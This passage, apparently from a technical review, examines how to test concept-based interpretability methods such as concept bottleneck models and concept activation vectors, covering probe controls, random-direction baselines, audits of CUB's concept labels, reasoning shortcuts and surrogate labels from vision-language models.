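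The second term comes from multiplying the probabilities that each rule fails to apply, which is valid only if the rules apply independently. The theorem doesn't state this condition, but it is false without it. Suppose the ten rules rest on ten concepts that always occur together, in 30% of images, and concept $j$ is present in all of those images and in half of the others. Every rule is then perfect, so $\alpha = 0$ and the bound is 2.8%. But no rule applies to the other 70% of images, and the known concepts can't predict which half of them contain concept $j$, so the lowest possible error is 35%.

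The bound can also fail when the concepts are independent. For example, ten independent concepts might each be present in 30% of images, with concept $j$ present whenever at least two of them are and decided by a coin flip otherwise. The rule "if concept $i$ is present, so is concept $j$" is then wrong in 2.0% of the images where it applies, which gives a bound of 4.8%. But at most one of the ten concepts is present in 14.9% of images, and the best possible predictor is wrong in half of those, or 7.5% of all images, which is above the bound. The proof also needs each rule to be as reliable on the images that earlier rules skipped as it is overall, and here the errors are concentrated in those images.

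A set of correlated concepts can still predict another one well, and adding more concepts usually helps. To get an actual figure, it's better to measure accuracy than to use the formula, by training a predictor for each concept on the true labels of all the others and recording its accuracy on held-out images. On CUB's class-level labels, the result should be close to 100%, since every species has its own combination of concepts and the other 111 labels will usually identify the species, which determines the remaining label. The theorem also only concerns what some predictor could do. The evidence that trained networks use other concepts in their predictions comes from experiments like those with the shapes.

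### Training a probe with no example of the concept

Unlike the species and correlated-concept controls, a control for the linear classifier behind a CAV, usually called a probe, needs no labels for the class or for other concepts. *Probing the Probes* trains a second probe on images that all lack the concept and compares it with the first.

The network was a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the images came from Broden, a dataset with outlines of objects and parts. The researchers used 148 kinds of object, such as horses, buildings and cars. For each one, the procedure was:

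1. Train an ordinary probe on the activations of 50 images with the object and 50 without.
2. Run this probe on further images without the object, and collect its false positives until there are 50.
3. Train a new probe with those 50 false positives as its "positive" examples and the original 50 images without the object as its negatives.
4. Test both probes on the same 100 new images with the object and 100 without.

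For horses, the new probe never sees a horse. It learns whatever made the first probe mistake other pictures for horses, which might be a field, a fence or a cow. (Anyone implementing this from the published pseudocode should note that its training step names the whole pool of extra negatives. The text and the diagram make clear that it should be the false positives alone.)

The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy, and the probes trained on false positives reached 74%. Guessing would score 50% on these balanced sets, so without any examples of the object, the second group scored 24 points above chance, compared with 31 for the ordinary probes. The paper concludes that probe accuracy does not reliably measure whether a CAV represents its concept, and it proposes replacements, including a "hard accuracy". I think the accuracy result is enough to support that conclusion.

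The paper also argues that ordinary probes get much of their accuracy from spurious correlations, meaning features that predict the concept but are not necessary for it. As evidence, it reports that the cosine similarity between the two CAVs averaged 0.62, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. For comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", objects that tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

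This step is less secure because the second probe's training examples were selected using the first, so some resemblance between them was inevitable. The probes also shared the same 50 negatives, which makes their directions more similar whatever the positives are. A better comparison would be the similarity between CAVs for different objects trained with shared negatives. Some false positives may also share visual features with the concept. For example, a probe that learned manes and long legs from pictures of donkeys would do quite well on horses, and that accuracy shouldn't be attributed to the background. The experiment shows that 74% is attainable without the concept, but it doesn't show how much of the ordinary probe's 81% came from the same features.

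Another practical weakness of the control is that it depends on the negatives containing no horses. If annotators missed some horses, the first probe will tend to flag images of them, and the second probe's training set will wrongly include those images as false positives. Anyone running this test should look through the 50 collected images for horses before trusting the result.

### Replacing the concepts with random directions

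The last control tests task accuracy with random concept vectors. Papers on post-hoc CBMs often report that the model classifies almost as well as the original network, which readers may take as a sign that the concepts are sound. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept vectors with ones whose numbers were drawn from a normal distribution, then trained a class predictor on the resulting scores. The predictor reached competitive task accuracy even though the vectors were meaningless.

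Their explanation is that the class predictor can use the scores to reconstruct the network's original activations. Suppose a network describes each image by 512 numbers, but these descriptions all lie on a single plane, so two coordinates determine all 512 numbers. The score along a random direction is then a known combination of the two coordinates. Two such scores give two equations in two unknowns. Solving them recovers the coordinates, and from those the 512 numbers and the class the original network would have chosen.

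In general, let the activations $a$ have $d$ numbers but lie in a flat subspace of $m$ dimensions. Then $a = Uz$, where the columns of $U$ span the subspace and $z$ holds the $m$ coordinates. A random matrix $P$ with $K$ rows produces $K$ scores, $c = \sigma(Pa)$, where $\sigma$ is a function such as tanh that can be undone. Undoing it gives $\sigma^{-1}(c) = PUz$. If $K \geq m$, this can be solved for $z$, and the activations are

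$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger}\,\sigma^{-1}(c),$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, which solves such a system of equations. The class predictor only has to apply the original network's final layer to this $a$, and its output is identical to the original's.

The exact result depends on four assumptions. The activations must lie in a flat subspace, but real activations are at best close to one, and errors can grow when the equations are nearly redundant. The original network's last step must be linear, which holds in the usual setup. The scores must keep their full precision, because reducing each one to a yes or no makes it impossible to undo $\sigma$ and recover the equations. There must be at least as many scores as dimensions in the subspace.

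The class predictor also matters. If $\sigma$ leaves the scores unchanged, the reconstruction is linear, so a linear class predictor can learn it. If $\sigma$ is tanh, the predictor would first have to invert it, which a linear layer can only approximate. Post-hoc CBMs often use a sparse linear layer, in which each class depends on only a few concepts, but the reconstruction generally needs all the scores. Sparsity should therefore make random directions harder to exploit, at least when there are few scores.

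Schmalwasser and colleagues also give a looser argument for activations that lie on a curved surface. A version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about random projections, shows that projecting onto enough random directions approximately preserves the distances between all points on such a surface. The number of directions needed depends largely on the surface's dimension, which may be far lower than $d$. A flexible class predictor could then undo the projection. The argument shows that a suitable predictor exists, but not that training would find it from a limited number of images.

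A control with random directions should use the same number of concepts, the same type of class predictor and the same sparsity, and average over several random draws. It also helps to repeat the comparison with fewer concepts. If ten named concepts classify much better than ten random directions, they carry more information about the class, though they could be proxies for other features. If a hundred named concepts do no better than a hundred random directions, the task accuracy is no evidence that the names are right.

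However, random directions give us no reason to doubt a high concept accuracy. A random vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and reversing it turns an AUC-ROC of 60% into 40%, so its average AUC-ROC is 50% for any concept. A post-hoc CBM could have good concept detectors even if its random control matched its task accuracy.

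## Checking concept labels made by people

Most scores for a concept detector compare its output with a label, so they inherit the label's faults. Suppose a photograph shows a bird from behind, but its label says "grey forehead". A detector that depends on the forehead will probably answer "absent" and lose a point, while one that recognises the species can answer "present" and gain one. It is therefore worth auditing the labels before testing any model on them. This takes a random sample of image-concept pairs, large enough to give each concept its own figures, and four questions:

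1. Is the concept visible in this image? Annotators need a "cannot tell" option, separate from "absent", for parts that are hidden, cropped or too small.
2. Do annotators agree? At least two people should label each pair without seeing each other's answers.
3. Does the label describe the image or its class? If all images of a class share a label, compare it with people's judgements of the individual images, and count the disagreements in each direction.
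4. Is the definition sharp enough for people to apply? When two annotators disagree, ask them to point at what they saw. If they point at the same feathers and use different words, the definition is at fault, and hiring more annotators won't fix it.

Raw agreement, like accuracy, is misleadingly high when concepts are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

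where $p_o$ is the share of labels that match and $p_e$ is the share that would match if the two sets of labels were unrelated. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

### How well CUB's labels describe its photographs

CUB has both kinds of label for the same 112 concepts, so Saralajew and colleagues could compare them directly. The workers also gave each label a certainty score from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definitely). For a threshold $t$, let $K_t$ be the set of image-concept pairs with a certainty of at least $t$. The agreement is

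$$\text{Agreement}(t) = \frac{1}{|K_t|} \sum_{(i,c) \in K_t} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_{i,c} = y_{s(i),c}\right],$$

where $\hat{y}_{i,c}$ is the worker's label for concept $c$ in image $i$, and $y_{s(i),c}$ is the class-level label for the species in that image. Over all pairs, this gives the 82% mentioned earlier. Keeping only the pairs with the highest certainty, about 55% of the total, raises this to about 84%.

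Unrelated labels would match 60% of the time at the base rates estimated earlier (at most 25% for the class-level labels and about 30% for the workers'), so an agreement of 82% gives a kappa of only about 0.55. Kappa would be even lower if the base rates were lower.

In 64–65% of the disagreements, the worker marked a concept that the class-level label lists as absent. In the rest, the worker didn't mark a concept that the class-level label lists as present. With the same base rates, the class-level labels omit at least 38% of what the workers marked, and the workers left unmarked at least a quarter of what the class-level labels list as present.

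Saralajew's team give three causes. The first is that the bird's pose, an obstruction or low resolution can hide a part. If a species has a distinctive leg colour, its class-level label lists that colour even for a photograph in which the legs don't show. Wings and tails are hidden especially often, and labels for wing and tail concepts agree less than those for concepts that are easy to see.

Majority voting also causes disagreements. Besides hiding differences between males and females, it can leave a species with no label for some feature. If 40% of the workers call a species' wings brown, 35% grey and 25% buff, no colour has a majority, so the class-level labels list none of them and every worker's answer counts as a disagreement. Split votes like this would help explain why most disagreements involve concepts that workers marked and the class-level labels omit.

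The remaining cause is that only one worker labelled each photograph, so individual mistakes went uncorrected. In one of the team's examples, a worker marked body and tail concepts in a photograph that shows only the bird's head.

The team did not measure how much each cause contributes, and it can't be worked out from the certainty scores. They conclude from the small rise to 84% that the mismatch is structural and doesn't come from hesitant workers. But a worker can be certain and wrong, and with one worker per photograph, we can't compute how often two would agree. The small rise is also weak evidence that hidden parts don't matter. A worker who can't see the tail will usually leave every tail colour unmarked, which matches the class-level label for every colour except the one the species has. Most labels for hidden parts therefore count as agreement, although neither the worker's label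 nor the class-level label describes anything visible in the photograph.

### Why accuracy far above 82% suggests species cues

A detector that reproduced the workers' labels exactly would score about 82% on the class-level labels. The CBM that Saralajew and colleagues trained on class-level labels scored 94.6%, so its detectors must often have given the species' typical answer on images where the worker saw something else.

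The same CBM's 81.1% match with the workers' labels makes it possible to estimate how often. Let $a$ be the share of pairs it gets right when the two labels agree, and let $x$ be the share of disputed pairs on which it matches the class-level label. Then

$$0.82a + 0.18x = 0.946, \qquad 0.82a + 0.18(1-x) = 0.811.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $0.18(2x - 1) = 0.135$, so $x$ is about 0.87. When the worker and the class-level label disagreed, the CBM's output matched the class-level label about 87% of the time. Even a CBM trained on the workers' own labels matched the class-level labels more often (84.1%) than the workers' labels (80.0%), which puts $x$ at about 0.61 for that model.

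Species cues are the most natural explanation, but worker mistakes could account for part of the result. If a worker overlooked a plainly visible yellow belly, a detector could match the class-level label by responding to the belly itself. Such mistakes might explain most of the 61%, since training on many photographs tends to average out individual errors. They are unlikely to explain the 87%, because the workers would have to be wrong in almost seven out of eight disputes, and many of those disputes concern parts that are difficult to see. The team's localisation tests also suggest species cues, since under class-level labels even detectors restricted to small patches often responded to the head when the concept concerned the body or wings.

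Anyone with both kinds of label can make this check more precise by reporting a detector's accuracy on the disputed pairs separately. A second person could relabel a few hundred of those pairs to show how many are worker mistakes.

### How well the true labels identify the species

The labels also limit how much a model can learn about the species from its concepts. To estimate this limit, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the species from the workers' 112 yes-or-no labels alone. They used the workers' labels because a classifier could look up the species from the class-level ones. They tried logistic regression, a small neural network and gradient-boosted decision trees. The neural network did best, classifying 37.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among the 200 species. Accuracy fell when they masked every label that the workers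 were less than certain about, so the doubtful labels still held useful information.

The reported task accuracy of CBMs and CEMs on the same birds is commonly above 70%. The labels alone do not explain this accuracy, so the models must be using other information in the image.

However, the team call 37.5% the centre of a "reference band", and a model that uses its concepts properly can exceed it. More careful labels for the same 112 concepts would probably identify more birds. Yes-or-no labels also discard detail in the photograph that a detector can legitimately use, such as whether a yellow belly is pale lemon or deep golden. The size of the dataset may matter too, because 4,796 training images is only about 24 per species, which is not many for learning how 112 noisy labels relate to 200 classes. A model that reaches 45% may therefore be using its concepts as intended. A score of 75%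 is a reason to ask where the extra information comes from, but it doesn't show that the concept scores are ungrounded.

### Concepts that mean different things to different people

Even if every bird were in full view, annotators would still disagree about some labels, because no photograph can show where "red" ends and "rufous" begins. Size is hard to judge when a bird is photographed against the sky, with nothing to measure it by. A person who calls the bird "medium" may have recognised what kind of bird it is and inferred its size from that. If so, a detector that infers size from the species is doing much the same as the annotator, and it isn't clear what better evidence it should use.

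Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, argue that a concept is interpretable only relative to a particular person. "Intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the patient. A familiar word that the annotators and the reader understand differently is more awkward, because neither will notice the difference.

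They define alignment between a model's scores and a set of underlying properties. Imagine that a person has a knob for each property of the scene, such as the colour of the crown or the length of the beak, and can watch the scores while turning the knobs. A score $M_j$ is aligned with a property $G_{\pi(j)}$ if

$$M_j = \mu_j(G_{\pi(j)}, N_j),$$

where $N_j$ is independent noise and two conditions hold:

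- As long as $G_{\pi(j)}$ stays fixed, turning the other knobs leaves $M_j$ unchanged.
- As $G_{\pi(j)}$ increases, the average value of $M_j$ always rises or always falls.

A "long beak" score that also changed with belly colour would violate the first condition. If the score depended only on the beak but rose for medium beaks and fell again for long ones, it would violate the second, and a reader could not tell what a high value meant. The definition can also apply to properties as a particular person perceives them, so a score can be aligned with one person's idea of "rufous" but not another's.

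Concept accuracy doesn't test the first condition, because in a fixed set of photographs nobody changes one concept while holding the others constant. Crown colour and belly colour, for example, keep whatever correlation they have among the birds. For vague concepts, the practical remedies are to merge options that people confuse, such as "red" and "rufous", or to give annotators a colour chart and examples of borderline cases.

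### What correct labels leave undecided

Visible, agreed and sharply defined labels can still fail to determine which property a detector learns. Suppose the concept is "yellow crown" and the only properties that vary are the colours of the crown and belly. Here are four detectors that a network might learn:

| Crown | Belly | Correct label | Crown detector | Belly detector | Yellow on either part | Yellow on both parts |
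|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Yellow | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Plain | Plain | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Yellow | Plain | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Plain | Yellow | Absent | Absent | Present | Present | Absent |

If the crown and belly of every training bird are either both yellow or both plain, all four detectors fit the labels perfectly. A bird with a yellow crown and a plain belly rules out the belly detector and the detector that fires only when both parts are yellow. Only a bird with a plain crown and a yellow belly rules out the detector that fires when either part is yellow.

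A set of $k$ yes-or-no concepts has $2^k$ possible combinations. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out that, in the worst case, ruling out every unintended solution requires concept labels for every combination. CUB's 112 concepts have about $5 \times 10^{33}$ combinations, and the class-level labels contain at most 200 of them.

The worst case assumes a network that can learn any rule equally well, but real networks learn some rules more easily than others. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that probes identified concepts consistently until the correlation between two concepts in the training data passed 0.5, while another method in the same comparison remained consistent up to 1. In the shape experiments of Heidemann and colleagues, accuracy began to drop at a correlation of about 0.9. The safe level of correlation therefore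 depends on the method and the data.

#### Learning concepts from class labels alone

Most formal work on this problem concerns a harder case, in which a model receives class labels but no concept labels. Marconato and colleagues use the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A model that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light, and every red light for a pedestrian, still stops the car at the right times. They call it a reasoning shortcut when a model predicts the right class from the wrong concepts.

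Shortcuts can be counted before anyone trains a model. Let $g$ be a true combination of concepts, let $\beta$ be the rule that turns a combination into a class, and let $\alpha$ be a mapping from true combinations to predicted ones. The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings that always give the right class on the training data, minus the intended one:

$$\#\{\alpha : \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\} - 1.$$

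For the car, three combinations mean "stop": a pedestrian alone, a red light alone, and both together. A mapping can send each of the three to any of the three, which gives $3^3 = 27$ mappings, 26 of which are shortcuts. If a pedestrian and a red light never appear together in the training data, the model can map that combination to anything, and the number of shortcuts rises to 35. If the class label had a different value for each of the four combinations, and all four occurred in training, there would be no shortcuts.

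Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, prove when a model can recover the intended concepts from class labels. For a fixed rule, the conditions amount to the following:

- The class depends on the image only through the listed concepts.
- Every image shows the value of every concept unambiguously.
- Each combination of concepts belongs to exactly one class.
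- The class predictor gains nothing by hedging. Splitting its belief between two combinations that give different classes never makes it more confident than the better of the two would.
- The number of shortcuts is zero.

With unlimited data, any model that fits the class labels as well as possible then predicts the true concepts. The paper also covers models that learn both the concepts and the rule linking them to classes, as CBMs do. For these models, the concepts are guaranteed only up to relabelling. The model might swap two concepts or exchange "present" and "absent", as long as the class predictor reverses the change.

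CUB doesn't meet these conditions. Birds have features beyond the 112 concepts that reveal their species, and some of the relevant parts aren't visible in many photographs. Even if the conditions held, the theorem would guarantee correct concept predictions on images like those in training, but it wouldn't determine which pixels produce them, so identifiability is a weaker property than grounding. For example, if every yellow-crowned bird sat on a particular kind of branch and no other bird did, a branch detector would count as having recovered the concept.

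#### Evidence from handwritten digits

Bortolotti and colleagues tested the theory on pairs of handwritten digits, using a CBM with no concept labels, where the concepts were the values of the two digits. When the class was the sum of the digits, which provably allows no shortcuts in this setup, the predicted digits had an F1 score of 0.99. (F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) When the class was whether the sum was odd or even, the F1 score for the digits fell to 0.09, although the score for the class was still 0.90. A model can predict this class from whether each digit is odd or even, so training doesn't require it to distinguish a 3 from a 7.

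Learning the rule along with the concepts greatly increases the number of shortcuts. With digits from 0 to 4, the odd-or-even task has 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model also learns it.

Labelling every concept solves only part of this. In another experiment, the training pairs were even-even, odd-odd and odd-even, and the test included pairs with the even digit first and the odd digit second. Some models also received direct training for the class predictor, which learned to predict the class from the true digits. The F1 scores for the class were:

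| Concept labels | Direct training of the class predictor | Familiar kinds of pair | Even digit first, odd digit second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All | No | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| All | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without either kind of help, a model can succeed on the familiar pairs by coding odd as 1 and even as 0 and subtracting the second digit from the first. On the new pairs this gives −1, an invalid answer. Full concept labels prevent the detectors from learning such a code, but the class predictor can still learn a rule that works only for the training combinations. The detectors may therefore be sound even when a CBM fails on a new combination of concepts, so the concept scores need to be checked separately from the class.

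#### Checking what the labels determine

A simple check for a dataset with concept labels is to count, for every pair of concepts, how many images show only the first, only the second, both and neither. If any of these counts is zero, the labels cannot separate some of the possible detectors, whatever their accuracy. The count should use instance-level labels where they exist, because majority voting removes the unusual individuals that would show the rarer combinations.

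Marconato and colleagues describe another check that needs no concept labels, which is to train several models to high task accuracy and compare their concept predictions on the same images. If the training data determined the concepts, models that fit the data optimally would have to agree, so persistent disagreement about a concept suggests that the data do not determine it. Agreement is weaker evidence, since networks with the same design and training data can all learn the same shortcut.

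## Checking concept labels taken from other datasets or vision-language models

Labelling thousands of images for a hundred concepts is expensive, so people who build post-hoc CBMs usually avoid it. Some train a detector for each concept on an auxiliary dataset that already has labels, such as Broden, and apply it to their own images. Others use a vision-language model (one trained on images together with text, such as CLIP) to generate surrogate labels for their own images. The detectors may be inaccurate on the new images, and the surrogate labels may be wrong.

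Schmalwasser and colleagues developed a test for each problem. They call the layer that turns a network's activations into concept scores "faithful" if it has the lowest possible expected error against the true concept labels of the task's images. This definition only concerns how well the scores match the labels, so a "yellow crown" detector that relies on the species could meet it without being grounded.

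### Learning concepts on another dataset

A "striped" detector trained on pictures of fabric may fail on birds, even though "striped" means the same thing in both. A theorem about models trained on one kind of data and used on another limits how badly it can fail:

$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \Omega + \lambda.$$

Here $J_{\text{task}}$ and $J_{\text{aux}}$ are the detector's expected errors on the task images and the auxiliary images, and $\Omega$ accounts for the limited number of samples. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that a single detector can achieve on the two datasets. The divergence $d$ measures how different the datasets are. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of detectors, between the share of task images and the share of auxiliary images on which the two detectors disagree.

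Leaving $\Omega$ aside, the bound follows in three steps. On the task images, the trained detector's error is at most the best shared detector's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. By the definition of $d$, this disagreement rate is at most $d/2$ higher than the rate on the auxiliary images. The rate on the auxiliary images is at most the sum of the two detectors' errors on those images. Combining these steps gives $J_{\text{aux}} + d/2 + \lambda$.

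Schmalwasser and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as negligible because, they argue, one rule fits both datasets if the concept means the same in each. But a linear layer must also be able to compute that rule from the fixed network's activations, and nothing guarantees that it can. The concept's meaning may also differ between the datasets. To compare CUB with Broden, the researchers matched "bill" to "beak", which is harmless, but also "upperparts" to "body", which is a different region of the bird.

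Nobody can check every pair of detectors, so in practice a classifier that tries to tell the datasets apart stands in for $d$. The published procedure, for each concept, is:

1. Collect images with the concept from the auxiliary dataset and images without it from the task dataset, and train the concept detector on them.
2. Draw a random sample of task images of about the same size.
3. Train a linear classifier on the network's activations to tell the set in step 1 from the sample in step 2.
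4. Measure its error $\epsilon$ on held-out images and compute $d \approx 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$.

The results are then averaged over the concepts. A classifier that can only guess has an error of 0.5, which gives a divergence of 0, and a perfect classifier gives a divergence of 2. The maximum is lower with this sampling because half of the images in step 1 are task images. If the sets are equal in size and at most half of the task images show the concept, the best classifier gets about a quarter of the images wrong, so $d$ can't go much above 1.

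On Elements, a synthetic dataset described below, the divergence had a correlation above 0.9 with the generalisation error, meaning the difference between a detector's error on the task images and on its own training domain. Between CUB and Broden the correlation was above 0.85. The appeal of the method is that it needs almost no concept labels for the task. (Step 1 does require task images that lack the concept, but for a rare concept a random sample will nearly do.)

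Part of this correlation probably comes from the sampling. When every positive example of "beak" is from Broden and every negative is from CUB, a detector can fit its training set perfectly by learning to distinguish the two datasets. It will then predict "absent" for every bird in CUB. The same differences between datasets that let the classifier in step 3 succeed can therefore make the detector fail. Drawing both the detector's positives and negatives from the same auxiliary dataset would prevent this and give a fairer test of the divergence.

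A concept detector can still work when the divergence is high. If every auxiliary image had a white border, for example, the classifier would easily separate the datasets, but a good beak detector might ignore the border. The bound is also a weak guarantee, since a divergence of 1 adds 50 percentage points to the permitted error. The divergence is more useful for choosing between several auxiliary datasets, followed by a check on some hand-labelled task images.

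### Having a model label the images

Surrogate labels come from several kinds of model. CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, so the label is the similarity between the embeddings of the image and a phrase such as "a yellow crown". Grounding DINO is an object detector that draws boxes around whatever matches a given phrase, so the label is "present" if it draws a box with enough confidence. Other systems get the label by asking a chatbot that accepts images whether the concept is in the picture.

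All of these make mistakes, but some mistakes do little harm. Let $c$ be the true label for a concept, $\tilde{c}$ the surrogate label and $\hat{c}$ the detector's prediction, and let $a_j$ be the $j$-th activation of the fixed network. For a linear detector with the usual losses, training on the surrogate labels stops when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{c} - \tilde{c})\,a_j\right] = 0 \quad \text{for every } j,$$

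since otherwise changing the weight on some activation would still reduce the loss. A detector that was optimal for the true labels would satisfy the same condition with $c$ in place of $\tilde{c}$. To see how far the trained detector is from this, add and subtract $\tilde{c}$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{c} - c)\,a_j\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{c} - \tilde{c})\,a_j\right]}_{=\,0} + \mathbb{E}\left[(\tilde{c} - c)\,a_j\right].$$

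Only the last term remains. The detector is therefore optimal for the true labels if the labelling errors $\delta = \tilde{c} - c$ are all zero, or if their product with each activation averages to zero.

Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a labeller that reports a boat whenever it detects water. Suppose 300 of 1,000 photographs show water, 100 of those also show a boat, and one activation is 1 for water and 0 otherwise. The labeller marks all 300 as "boat", so $\delta$ is 1 in the 200 water photographs without a boat. The average of $\delta$ times the water activation is 0.2, and training puts weight on water. If the labeller had instead missed 20 boats and wrongly marked 20 water photographs without a boat, for reasons unrelated to the pictures' content, the errors would have cancelled in this average.

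Flipping labels at random is also fairly harmless, though for a slightly different reason. If a share $q$ of the labels is flipped, the average surrogate label for an image is $q + (1-2q)c$. With $q$ at 25%, this is 0.75 for photographs with a boat and 0.25 for those without. A detector trained on enough of these labels gives less extreme scores than it should, but it still ranks photographs with boats above the others, and a threshold of 0.5 still separates the two groups.

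#### Measuring the errors

The first proposed measure is the average size of the errors, $|\delta|$. The second, computed for each concept, is the absolute Pearson correlation between $\delta$ and each activation, averaged over activations. Both need true labels, so anyone without them has to label a sample by hand. The sample can't be tiny, because with $n$ images, even errors unrelated to the activations produce an average absolute correlation of about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.08 for 100 images.

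On Elements and on the first 50 CUB concepts, the errors of CLIP, Grounding DINO and DINOv3 (another image network, used here with text) were significantly correlated with the activations. Errors from random label flips were not. This is a little surprising, because a flip turns "present" into "absent" only where the concept is present, and "absent" into "present" only where it is absent, so the signed errors should correlate with any activation that tracks the concept. The result makes sense if no single activation tracked a concept closely, or if the errors were measured without their sign.

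A safer version would compute the correlation separately for images with the concept and images without it. Random label flips then give a correlation near zero in both groups. The boat labeller still gives a high correlation among photographs without a boat, because it mislabels exactly those that show water.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that needs no labels, but it tests the list of concepts and not the individual labels. The check computes the similarity of each image to every concept, standardises the similarities and turns them into probabilities $p_k$ that add up to 1. The entropy of these probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is low when a few concepts stand out and high when none does. A list of random strings should do badly on this check, although linear models built on random strings still reached over 85% task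 accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet, much as models with random directions do. Low entropy doesn't show that the labels are right, however, because a labeller that confidently reports boats on empty water would also do well.

### Replacing the class predictor with the correct rule

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) designed Elements, a set of generated images of coloured, textured shapes, in *Explaining Explainability*. Researchers can use it to compare these problems where the right answers are known. Its simple version has three colours, four shapes and three textures, giving 10 concepts and 36 combinations. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a network on images of several objects, froze it, and used it for the new task of naming the colour, texture and shape of a single object.

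They trained some concept layers with correct labels on four kinds of images: the single-object images, images in which every object had the concept, images in which at least one object did, and visually different images such as abstract patterns. They trained others on single-object images with either surrogate labels or correct labels after flipping 25% of them at random.

Each concept layer was then tested with two class predictors. One was trained on the layer's own scores in the usual way, and the other applied the correct rule, which classifies an object as a red striped square if it is red, striped and a square. A trained class predictor can compensate for wrong concept scores by learning what they actually respond to, but the correct rule can't.

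| Source of the concept labels | Similarity to reference direction | Concept accuracy on the task | Task accuracy, trained predictor | Task accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images | 0.96 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.97 | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with it | 0.57 | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different pictures | 0.47 | 77% | 100% | 21% |
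| Task images, 25% of labels flipped | 0.02 | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 0.05 | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 0.05 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 0.02 | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Task accuracy with a trained predictor was almost perfect in every row, so it couldn't reveal any of the failures. The concepts learned from visually different pictures were 98% accurate on those pictures, and a predictor trained on them classified the new objects perfectly, but task accuracy fell to 21% with the correct rule. The layer trained on randomly flipped labels lost almost no accuracy, as the derivation predicts. With Grounding DINO's labels, the correct rule did little better than guessing among the 36 classes, which would give 2.8%.

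Each single-object image shows exactly three of the ten concepts, so always answering "absent" gives a concept accuracy of 70%. The layers trained with CLIP and DINOv3 scored below this baseline, and the one trained on visually different pictures scored only seven points above it.

The detectors in the second row of the table have 70% concept accuracy but reach 99% under the correct rule. They probably learned "red" from images full of red objects, so a single red object doesn't raise the score above the threshold. They almost always answer "absent" but still give red objects higher "red" scores than green ones. The correct rule must use those graded scores, because "absent" answers alone couldn't identify any class. AUC-ROC would have shown that these detectors rank images well.

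The correct-rule test requires a known rule, which most real datasets lack. The nearest substitute is the class predictor from independent training, which is fitted to true concept labels. It should be fitted to instance-level labels where possible, because it can learn little more than the species table from CUB's class-level labels.

### Two results that need explaining

#### An accurate detector that points the wrong way

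The similarity column gives the cosine similarity between each concept's direction and a reference direction learned from correct labels on the task images. The layer trained with random flips was 98% accurate with a similarity of 0.02, so its directions evidently detected the same concepts as the reference directions despite being nearly perpendicular to them.

This can happen when the activations occupy only some of the available dimensions. A vector perpendicular to every activation can then be added to a detector's weights without changing any score. If that vector is 50 times as long as the original weights, the similarity between the old and new weights is 0.02. How the layers were trained may also matter, because the reference directions were CAVs, like those in the first four rows, while the surrogate-label models train their concept layers differently.

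Direction similarity is therefore hard to compare across methods. In the first four rows, it ranked the layers in nearly the same order as the correct rule did. In the last four, it stayed between 0.02 and 0.05, although accuracy under the correct rule ranged from 4% to 98%. Correlating the scores that the two directions give to the same task images would be a better comparison, because it ignores differences between the directions that don't affect the scores.

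#### The best labeller on one measure and the worst on another

Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation between errors and activations, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore prefer it as a labeller by this criterion, but it came last under the correct rule, with 4%.

The differences in correlation are small. The measure is also undefined for concepts that the labeller gets entirely right, which for Grounding DINO included "blue" and "triangle", and it is a poor guide to how much information the labels contain. If a labeller never marks "striped" as present, its errors fall exactly on the striped objects, so they correlate with each activation as strongly as the stripes do. That correlation can be modest for each activation separately, even if the activations together identify stripes perfectly. Useless labels can therefore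 have a low error correlation. Grounding DINO did have trouble detecting most of the concepts, which the researchers attribute to its training on natural images.

The 4% result came from the model with a concept accuracy of 85%, the highest of the three vision-language models. With ten concepts, 85% accuracy means an average of 1.5 wrong answers per image, and one can be enough to give the wrong class. These errors may not fully explain the result, because perfect scores for "blue" and "triangle", with guesses for everything else, would name the right object 11% of the time if all combinations were equally common. A result of 4% suggests that some scores pushed the rule toward the wrong object, for example because one concept scored high in every image. The correct-rule test depends on whether scores for different concepts are comparable, so a failure doesn't mean that every detector is bad.

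The correlation measure can show that a labeller's errors are systematic, but it isn't suitable for ranking labellers. Comparing the trained detectors with hand-made labels, one concept at a time, is a better way to do that. Grounding DINO is also not fully comparable with the other labellers, because its labels were used to train a different kind of CBM.

### Surrogate labels for photographs

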